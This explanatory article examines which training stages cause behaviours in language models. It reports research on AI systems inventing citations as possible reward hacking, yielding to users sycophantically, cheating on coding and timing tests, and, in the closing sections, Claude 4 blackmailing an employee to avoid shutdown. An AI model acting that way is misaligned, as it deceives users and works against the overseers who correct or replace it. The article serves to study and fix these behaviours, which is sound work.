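Naboulsi wanted to know whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If answers with sources scored higher, without any check that the sources were real, invented sources would raise the score too. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would then rise most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it.

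The prediction failed, as fabrication rose by about as much on well-known works as on lesser-known ones. This wasn't strong evidence against the idea, because with twelve checkpoints the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of the citations in Tülu 3's answers, but not on whether the cited works existed. When it compared answers from OLMo 2's base and final models, it scored the final model's higher 86% of the time. This was almost entirely because those answers had more citations, since that figure fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number. A reward based on the number of sources would therefore favour models that fabricate more, but the study doesn't show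 that any developer used one.

Obedience would explain the results as well as reward hacking does. SFT teaches a model to do what users ask, and a model that can't recall a source may comply by inventing one. Most of the rise came before any preference or reward training, which fits this explanation, although the models that wrote the SFT answers may have learned the habit from rewards in their own training. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

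### A grader that changed partway through

Naboulsi's grader became stricter during the study. It judged 31,980 citations, and labelled 37% of the first 16,500 as fabricated but about 49% of the rest. The mix of models and questions hardly changed, so the grader must have changed, though Naboulsi couldn't establish why.

The checkpoints were spread almost evenly over the whole grading period, and a statistical test found no sign that the drift affected some training stages more than others (p = 0.83). If the grader had judged all the base models first and all the final models last, the drift would have looked like a 12-point effect of post-training. Naboulsi also had the grader repeat 500 earlier judgments with identical instructions, and it changed its verdict on about one in six.

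Measured against Naboulsi's own labels for 150 citations, the whole checking process caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it flagged as invented were invented. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but the differences between base and post-trained models are far too large to be explained by such errors.

### Does human feedback cause flattery?

Many researchers attribute flattery to training on human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave a reason for this view: people and preference models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user. But Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RL from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM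 base models, while the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's base models.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families with three measures of flattery. Their results for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model depended heavily on which measure they used.

| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion weights | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
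| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a right answer when the user argues | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

SFT lowered the first score, raised the second moderately and accounted for nearly all of the rise in the third. RL, which followed preference optimisation, produced the largest increase in agreement with opinions.

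Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model family and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it probably isn't the main cause of flattery. They also point out that the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score measured after preference optimisation. The base models already had much of that score, however, so it can't all be attributed to SFT. On the first test, all three base models scored higher than the finished models.

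The apparent effect of a training stage also depends on which checkpoints are compared. In SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, the first score was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after midtraining and 53.4% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the score from the midtraining checkpoint, although comparing only the base model with the SFT checkpoint would suggest that SFT reduced the behaviour.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that DPO had a much larger effect on the same Olmo model. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the right answers in 11 different ways. The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Both teams found a rise during DPO in Olmo 3 and a fall in Tülu 3, so they disagree only about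 the size of the change. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, which escalated to detailed arguments and citations. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to those most of the time, which left less room for an increase.

The two families probably differ because of their DPO data. About half of Olmo 3's pairs favour Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, and the larger model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's DPO stage with pairs made this way, the model's rate of giving in more than doubled from the SFT level, instead of falling slightly as it had originally. So whether DPO increases flattery depends on which models wrote the answers.

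None of these comparisons tests human feedback directly, because nobody compared the answers in the Qwen pairs and a GPT model judged most of the others. Human preferences could also have influenced the models earlier, during SFT. Yang and colleagues note that much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, so some of the flattery that appears at SFT may come from that training.

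### Two behaviours under one name

Yao and colleagues explain much of the dispute by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lines of models on multiple-choice questions. In one version, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

Every base model gave some weight to a claim made before the question, and more to a professor's than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training often made such claims change the answer less frequently, but not because the model gave them less weight. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the suggested one:

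$$\text{gap} = \ln \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

A claim reduces the gap between the natural log probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if this reduction, called the push, is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested one 0.2, a gap of 0.9. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, although the claim influenced both equally. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the model more independent.

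The tendency to give up an answer after an objection appeared mostly in post-training. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models generally kept their answers, while the released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers. The stage responsible differed between Tülu 3, where the tendency was strongest after SFT and weaker after DPO, and OLMo 2, where it grew at every stage.

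The early studies that found flattery in base models measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt. They showed that this agreement doesn't require human feedback, but the finding doesn't apply to a chatbot that backs down in conversation.

Huang and Cai's much larger study complicates this division. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, mostly on moral judgments. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark was an important control because, after its first round of pretraining, Olmo 3 reversed 46% of the verdicts even without pressure. Disagreement added 24 percentage points. This added effect rose to 59 points early in midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. In most lines, base models already gave in to disagreement, and post-training raised or lowered the average. This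 seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' results, but in this study the model was defending a verdict that it might never have given itself.

Post-training mostly determines the questions on which a finished model gives in to disagreement. In one story, a person put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. With disagreement, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's chatbot, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai say they can locate such changes but can't isolate their causes, because the data, the training method and the amount of training all change together.

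### Why an increment is not a stage effect

Even a perfectly measured change between checkpoints can give the wrong idea of what a stage contributed. For example, a habit might become common only if a model goes through both SFT and RL.

| Training after the base model | Rate of the habit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| SFT only | 2% |
| RL only | 2% |
| SFT, then RL | 12% |

Skipping either SFT or RL would have left the final model at 2% instead of 12%, so each stage has an effect of ten points by Zhang and colleagues' definition. A researcher with the usual three checkpoints would see 1%, 2% and 12%. The rise of one point after SFT and ten after RL would make RL look responsible for almost all of the increase.

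Increments always add up to the total change, which is 11 points here, so they are easy to mistake for how much of the change each stage caused. The stage effects, however, add up to 20 points. The increment and the effect are equal for the last stage, but measuring the effect of an earlier stage requires a model like the one in the third row, which developers rarely train.

Naboulsi's study has the same gap. Invented citations increased by far the most during SFT, but a model trained with DPO directly from the base model might have invented just as many, or hardly any.

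Huang and Cai tested the five experimental versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL. They measured how well the base model's responses to pressure predicted which questions the final model would give in on, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The scores were between 0.33 and 0.94 for these five versions, compared with 0.09 for the regular Instruct model and 0.04 for Think. Skipping SFT and DPO apparently left much more of the base model's pattern in place, but the RL training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skipped stages.

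### Tendencies that a later stage brings out

An early stage can also change a model in a way that ordinary tests don't detect until after later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion weights and pretrained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which described harmful requests and included unsafe draft answers with criticism of them. They then put all six copies through identical SFT and DPO.

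After SFT, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then reduced the web copy's refusal rate by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24. The 8-point difference varied little over three repeats with different random seeds. A similar difference appeared when RL on a maths task replaced DPO.

The 8-point loss in refusals must come from the choice of pretraining text, because DPO was the same for both copies. Looking only at the change during each stage would be misleading here, since the choice of text seems to make no difference to refusals at the SFT checkpoint and the whole loss occurs during DPO.

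Lu and colleagues found this protection only when the safety text came last in pretraining. It almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens of safety text were a tiny fraction of the pretraining up to that point, as they would be in a commercial model. The result shows that such hidden differences can exist, but not that they are large in commercial chatbots.

A difference in behaviour between checkpoints is still a useful clue to its cause. If a behaviour first appears during DPO, as one kind of harmful compliance does in OLMo 2, the DPO data are a sensible place to start.

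### Ruling out the effect of longer training

A later checkpoint has had more training than an earlier one, as well as a different kind. A habit that was already growing during SFT might have kept growing if SFT had continued. One way to check is to run SFT for longer before starting the next stage. The change should appear during the extra SFT if longer training causes it, but only after the next stage starts if that stage causes it.

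Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) used this control in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained it to reason in its internal states instead of in words. They started with written reasoning steps and replaced one more of them every five epochs (passes through the training data). The model had to follow a chain of links between concepts and identify which of two concepts the chain led to.

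To test whether the model followed the links, Jin and colleagues edited one so that the other answer became correct. During the stages with two and then three replaced steps, the model's accuracy on unedited problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But the share of solved problems on which it switched to the new answer after an edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

The delayed run kept the model at two replaced steps for six more epochs. The share stayed level during those epochs, then fell in the first epoch with three replaced steps, so longer training alone didn't cause the fall. The share also fell at this point in two further runs on the normal schedule, but the delayed run used only one small model and one task.

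The control doesn't show which part of the new stage mattered, because that stage both removed a written step and added an internal one. Jin and colleagues therefore trained each internal state to predict the first token of the concept that the replaced step led to. With this change, the final share was 30% instead of 10%, so losing the written steps as training targets was probably part of the cause.

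The equivalent control for a chatbot would be to continue SFT or DPO for about as long as RL would take, then compare the result with the RL checkpoint. Olmo 3.1 Think comes from a longer stretch of the same RL run as Olmo 3 Think, so comparing the two shows what more of the same RL does.

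## Training again with a stage or its data changed

To measure a stage effect, a developer needs a model that skipped one stage and went through all the others. The checkpoints saved during training rarely include such a model, but the developer can create one by training again with a stage, a dataset or a reward signal removed or replaced. This is called an ablated training run, and it gives the most direct evidence of what caused a behaviour. If the original and ablated runs differ only in that change and the behaviour appears in only one, either the change or chance explains the difference.

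### Skipping, replacing or stopping early

Skipping a stage shows whether the later stages would have produced the same behaviour anyway. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, trained a language model from scratch and saved copies at several points during pretraining. They gave some copies SFT, some RL, and some SFT followed by RL. RL worked even on early copies, and RL alone often scored about as well as SFT followed by RL.

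Removing data often changes several things at once. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a model learned to solve geometry problems from a teacher model's solutions, which a filter had selected. Removing the filter changed the correctness, completeness, length, difficulty and number of the solutions, and the model retrained on them reached an answer only 62% of the time. To narrow down the cause, the researchers built another dataset selected only for complete solutions, which recovered much of the filter's benefit. Replacing data avoids some of these problems because the number of examples and the prompts can stay the same.

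Stopping training early is the cheapest option. Comparing a model trained only through SFT with the finished model shows the combined effect of the later stages, but not each stage's share.

As with Olmo 3's RL prompts, a developer who changes an early stage must also choose whether to keep or regenerate the data that later stages took from the original model. Suppose a habit occurs in 12% of a chatbot's answers, and the developer retrains it with cleaner SFT data. If the developer keeps the old preference pairs, some of which contain the old model's answers, the habit might fall only to 9%. If the new model writes new pairs, the habit might fall to 3%. The drop to 9% reflects only the SFT data's direct effect through the weights, while the drop to 3% also includes their effect on later data. A company that wants to know how its chatbot would have behaved if trained on the cleaner data from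 the start needs the second figure.

### How many runs are enough

A developer trains each version several times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

Suppose a habit's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With $k$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between them is

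$$\text{SE} = 3\sqrt{2/k}$$

With three runs of each version, the standard error is 2.4 points. The 95% margin is about 7 points, nearly three times as large, because so few runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. A real difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With ten runs of each, the margin falls to about 3 points. With one run of each, the developer can't estimate the variation at all.

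Published error bars often leave this variation out, as Huang and Cai's did. *Do As I Do* used four seeds for each version, but the error bars in its main chart cover only variation between test questions for those four models. A separate set of intervals covers variation between seeds.

### Two base models crossed with two datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied whether language models get their cognitive biases from pretraining or from supervised finetuning (SFT). A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what percentage of something it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. They scored the difference between the answers from −1 to 1. They measured 32 biases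 this way.

Itzhak and colleagues chose two models with opposite tendencies. After SFT, Google's T5 scored 0.50 on one measure of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo, an early model from the Allen Institute, scored −0.32. T5 had been trained on the Flan dataset and OLMo on Tulu-2, so either the base model or the dataset could explain the difference. The researchers therefore trained both base models on both datasets, with three seeds for each of the four combinations.

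Most models built on OLMo kept negative scores on this measure, and most built on T5 kept positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on. To compare the models on all 32 scores, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Difference |
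| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 12% |
| By SFT dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 | 4% |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1% |

Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models trained on the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. But the difference was a modest 12%, so the groups overlap a good deal. The base models also differ in other ways, including size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining data caused the difference.

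Chance also affected the results, with some biases near zero with one random seed and much stronger with another. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged the bias scores across the three seeds for each model trained on its original dataset, the averages correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own finished models.

One reason for these moderate correlations may be the training method. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the result is

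$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the lowest that the researchers tried, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 0.5 million. This limits how far SFT can move the model, which favours the conclusion that pretraining matters more. The researchers checked that their models had gained at least 85% as much on a general knowledge test as the developers' versions had, but a knowledge test says little about biases. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

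To check whether low-rank training alone produced the main result, they examined six models that other people had made from Llama 2 and Mistral with full fine-tuning on one of two datasets. These models also grouped by base model, which makes that explanation less likely, although six models from different teams are a small and uncontrolled sample.

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two SFT datasets and asked them 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration. In WildChat, about 72% of the sampled answers on such topics were neutral. In Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca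 raised it by only 1 point, but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. Much of the change came early in SFT.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed these positions very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in each pair usually took the same position and differed mainly in style, which probably explains the small change. They therefore wrote 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised support on immigration by 53 points. Training on the same data with PPO, an RL method, left support unchanged, probably because PPO penalises departures from the SFT model.

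The two studies are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different base models and two general-purpose datasets, neither designed to change biases. Bhatia and colleagues compared datasets that contained clearly different positions. Which stage looks most important depends on how much an experiment changes each one, and a stage that has a small effect with one dataset could still have a large effect with another.

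### Pretraining on different text about AI

Pretraining data include a great deal of text about AI, some of it science fiction about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and then midtrained on another 50 billion.

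The team trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the remaining two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. The synthetic documents for one model described AIs that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described AIs that behaved well.

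Each test question gave an AI assistant a dilemma and two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the new AI loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the old AI's goals. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and held back another 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

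| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, using Olmo 3's data. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text that included accounts of well-behaved AIs chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. A difference that began in pretraining therefore remained after post-training.

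The stories about misbehaving AIs had made the base model worse, but after post-training this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Someone who had tested only the base models would have got the direction of this effect on the final chatbot wrong.

The gap between 9% and 34% is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. The team could train each version only once, and its error bars reflect variation across eight wordings of the questions. The ordinary model also used an existing pretraining checkpoint, while the models with added documents were trained on their data in a different order. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the post-training didn't include RL.

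### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on 230,000 about misbehaving AIs, and a third trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

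On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. On other tests, they mostly did not follow that order. In chat, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third, and on one benchmark the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did best. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could solve only by cheating, all three scored about the same on average.

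This difference is a reason to be wary of applying results from small models to commercial ones, but model size may not explain it. OpenAI also used fewer synthetic tokens, added them later, trained the models with reinforcement learning and let them reason before answering. Any of these could have weakened the effect. The choice of test also matters, because the effect was clearest on questions that closely resembled the documents.

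### Gemini without the later stages

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal Google DeepMind post from June 2026 by Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, reports an ablation on two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team took the base model of each, gave it only SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared it with the released version.

The safety tests measured how often the models made bad choices in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. In another test, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat on the timing. The team also took 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had other models check the answers for unwanted behaviour.

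Across these tests, the SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL. The team doesn't extend this conclusion to other companies' models and warns that the pattern may change in future versions of Gemini.

Usage records can help to identify a stage effect by supplying realistic questions for a model that skipped the later stages, as the 50,000 prompts did here. However, the team expects many of the behaviours its graders flagged to be false alarms, which make two models look more alike. If one model misbehaves in 0.1% of answers and the other in 0.3%, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the measured rates would be about 2.1% and 2.3%. The threefold difference between the models would then be hard to see.

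The finding is also limited to the later stages as Google ran them. One commenter suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, in which case a different kind of RL could still have a large effect. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from SFT and how much from pretraining. The experiment can't show this, because both versions of each model had been through both stages. The same commenter asked whether the SFT-only models used exactly the same data and settings as the released ones. The post doesn't make this clear.

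### Swapping the teacher's answers

The same team found that when SFT produces an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published on 14 June 2026, reports the experiments the team ran to find out why.

The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test used 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
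- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived scenario, the model uses private information to threaten someone.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

Seven hypotheses could explain why the trait persisted after filtering. For example, the remaining examples might contain mild versions of the trait that a filter can't detect. The model might infer from all its examples what sort of assistant it is, and adopt other traits that fit. Or pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no ordinary SFT data would remove it.

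To distinguish between them, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and paired the same prompts with four sets of answers. One set was the answers already in Olmo's data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one set from each. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model separately on each set.

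When trained on Gemini's answers, the model still showed date confusion and blackmail. When it was trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts, both largely disappeared, so neither pretraining alone nor the choice of prompts can explain them. When Gemini, Kimi or GLM was the teacher, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's, although the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

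Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and who wrote the answers then made little difference. Perhaps Olmo's prompts include few frustrating conversations, or Gemini's include many in which the model answers with distress. Pretraining also seems to play a part, because Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data. The three unwanted traits therefore don't all have the same source, even within one model.

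### Why dropping and swapping give different results

The team then tried to find out which answers mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The team changed the answers to these prompts, or dropped the prompts, and trained the model again.

An invented model helps to explain the results. Suppose the trait's strength is a weighted average over the training examples:

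$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if Gemini wrote answer $i$ and 0 if the answer came from Olmo's data. The weight $w_i$ measures how much example $i$ affects the model's behaviour in the test. If $w_i$ is 1 for each of the 734 date-related examples and 0.02 for each of the other 9,266, the others have a total weight of about 185.

| The 734 date-related examples | The other 9,266 | Trait in the invented model | What Google DeepMind found |
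| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | 100% | Date confusion |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | 100% | Almost no change |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | 20% | No date confusion |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | 80% | Date confusion |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | 0% | No date confusion |

Dropping the date-related examples removes them from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The result then depends on the weaker evidence in the remaining examples, all of which still comes from Gemini. Swapping in Olmo's answers gives the model 734 direct examples of the opposite behaviour, which outweigh everything else. Dropping therefore shows how the model handles dates without direct examples, while swapping shows the effect of training it to behave differently.

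The results for blackmail were similar. Swapping the answers to the 540 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play affected blackmail, but dropping those prompts made almost no difference. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with dramatic scenarios, and that role-play answers pass on this tendency.

The evidence is stronger for date-related answers than for role-play. None of the other groups of prompts the team tried affected date confusion more than expected for their size, whereas nearly all of them affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, selected because one of the models had refused them, raised the blackmail rate. Blackmail results were also noisier. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as it would in the invented model, but a small share was enough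 to produce blackmail.

Nobody yet knows what in the remaining answers causes a trait to persist after filtering. They may contain mild versions of it, or the model may generalise from them to a whole character that includes the trait. Either way, a test that deletes only a few examples could lead researchers to wrongly rule out the SFT data as the cause. Methods that estimate the influence of single examples have the same problem.

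*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in scenarios like the blackmail test. The team had Claude respond to thousands of similar temptations and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses with instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Both datasets showed only good behaviour, so changing how the responses explained good actions was more effective than just selecting for those actions.

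### Traits from an earlier model

Google DeepMind's experiments show that answers from a teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can pass on date confusion, but not how the teacher acquired it. The teacher may have acquired it in pretraining, SFT or RL. If it was in RL, the student's date confusion originated in the teacher's RL, even if the student's own RL contributed nothing.

Suppose a teacher model uses a phrase in 1% of its answers before RL and in 12% afterwards. A new model trains on the teacher's post-RL answers in SFT and then goes through its own RL.

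| Change to training | New model's final rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| New model skips RL | 10% |
| SFT answers come from the teacher before its RL | 1% |

A developer who tests only the new model will correctly conclude that the phrase came from its SFT data and that its RL made no difference. But the phrase was in those data only because of RL on an earlier model. The answer to "Which stage caused this?" therefore depends on which model's training is meant.

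Developers deliberately pass on the results of RL from one model to another, because this transfers skills efficiently. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model whose developers collected training examples from several RL runs of a larger model, Muse Spark. They kept examples that had scored above a threshold and preferred those from later in training, when Muse Spark's skills were more developed. They excluded examples that revealed Muse Spark's identity, so that the smaller model wouldn't mistake itself for Muse Spark. But if a reward favours an odd habit, selecting high-scoring answers will favour it too.

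Filtering can fail even when developers know which trait to look for. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes tests in which a teacher model had a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, but wrote only numbers or symbols. The researchers removed explicit mentions of the trait and used a matched teacher without the trait as a control, but the trait could still become easier to recover as the amount of data grew. Researchers call the transfer of traits through apparently unrelated data subliminal learning, and usually associate it with teachers and students that started from the same initial weights. Google DeepMind doubts that this explains its own results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

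This helps to reconcile the Gemini results, in which RL made little difference, with OpenAI's finding that the goblins came mainly from a reward in RL. The two findings would conflict only if SFT and RL were separate sources of behaviour. If GPT-5.5 learned to mention goblins during SFT on reused rollouts, a version whose training stopped after SFT, like the Gemini ones, might mention them about as often as the released model.

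Google DeepMind has the retrained models that OpenAI's account lacks, but it didn't trace the teacher's traits back through the teacher's training. It could do this by generating answers to the same 10,000 prompts with earlier checkpoints of Gemini 3.1 Pro and training a new student on each set of answers. If date confusion appeared only in students trained on the teacher's post-RL answers, the teacher's RL would be the likely source.

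The results on dropping and swapping also raise a doubt about OpenAI's remedy, which included filtering creature words out of its training data. If the remaining answers are still playful, a model trained on them might still mention goblins or adopt some other favourite. Replacing the filtered answers with equally playful ones that don't mention creatures might work better. However, a particular word may be easier to remove than an attitude to dates, and OpenAI also removed the reward.

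### Where Claude's tendency to blackmail came from

In Anthropic's version of the blackmail test, a model handling a company's email discovers that an employee who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs, and that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in none.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail test. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect. Or Claude might have learned from pretraining how AIs in dramatic stories behave, and its safety training might have failed to cover situations like the test. The team now thinks the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of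 Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools the model has in the test.

In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This suggests that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general. In another experiment, researchers trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, then added a small amount of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to safety reinforcement learning also improved behaviour, even though the tasks didn't require the tools.

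These experiments show that changing what a base model expects of AIs changes how often it resorts to blackmail. Like other successful fixes, they are weaker evidence of what caused the problem in Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that post-training wasn't the source because behaviour improved during RL, even in a model without the extra documents. But that run used only tasks that target harmlessness, which the team chose because they seemed most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so it doesn't test whether RL on coding or other skills made Claude 4 more willing to blackmail. To test that, Anthropic would need to repeat Claude 4's training without the coding and other skills tasks, or at least run the blackmail test on checkpoints from before and after them. It hasn't published results from either.

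If the third explanation is right, whether pretraining or post-training caused the blackmail depends on what Claude 4's training is compared with. The blackmail would still have happened without any safety training, so by the definition of a stage effect, safety training wasn't the cause. But better safety training would have prevented it, so Anthropic could reasonably treat the gap in its safety training as the fault to fix.

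Google DeepMind's results fit this explanation less well. The Gemini 3 Flash base model's training data presumably included similar stories, yet the model rarely blackmailed anyone after SFT on Olmo's answers. This version noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but even when it did, it was the least likely to take it. The teacher's answers therefore mattered for Gemini. Perhaps Olmo's data happened to teach a more restrained character, or Claude and Gemini acquired the same behaviour in different ways.

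### Cost, and the limits of small models

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100s, which are high-end graphics processors, or more than two years on a single one. Testing one change to the data with three random seeds for each version would take six runs, or about 120,000 hours, and these models are far smaller than the leading chatbots. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different data but rejected the idea as unrealistically expensive.

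Changing later stages takes much less computing, because all the versions can share a base model. Google DeepMind's swapping experiments used only 10,000 prompts, so the team could test many guesses, each with its own training run. However, Gemini's real SFT data may contain different prompts and far more examples, so an answer that matters in a set of 10,000 might have little effect in one of millions.

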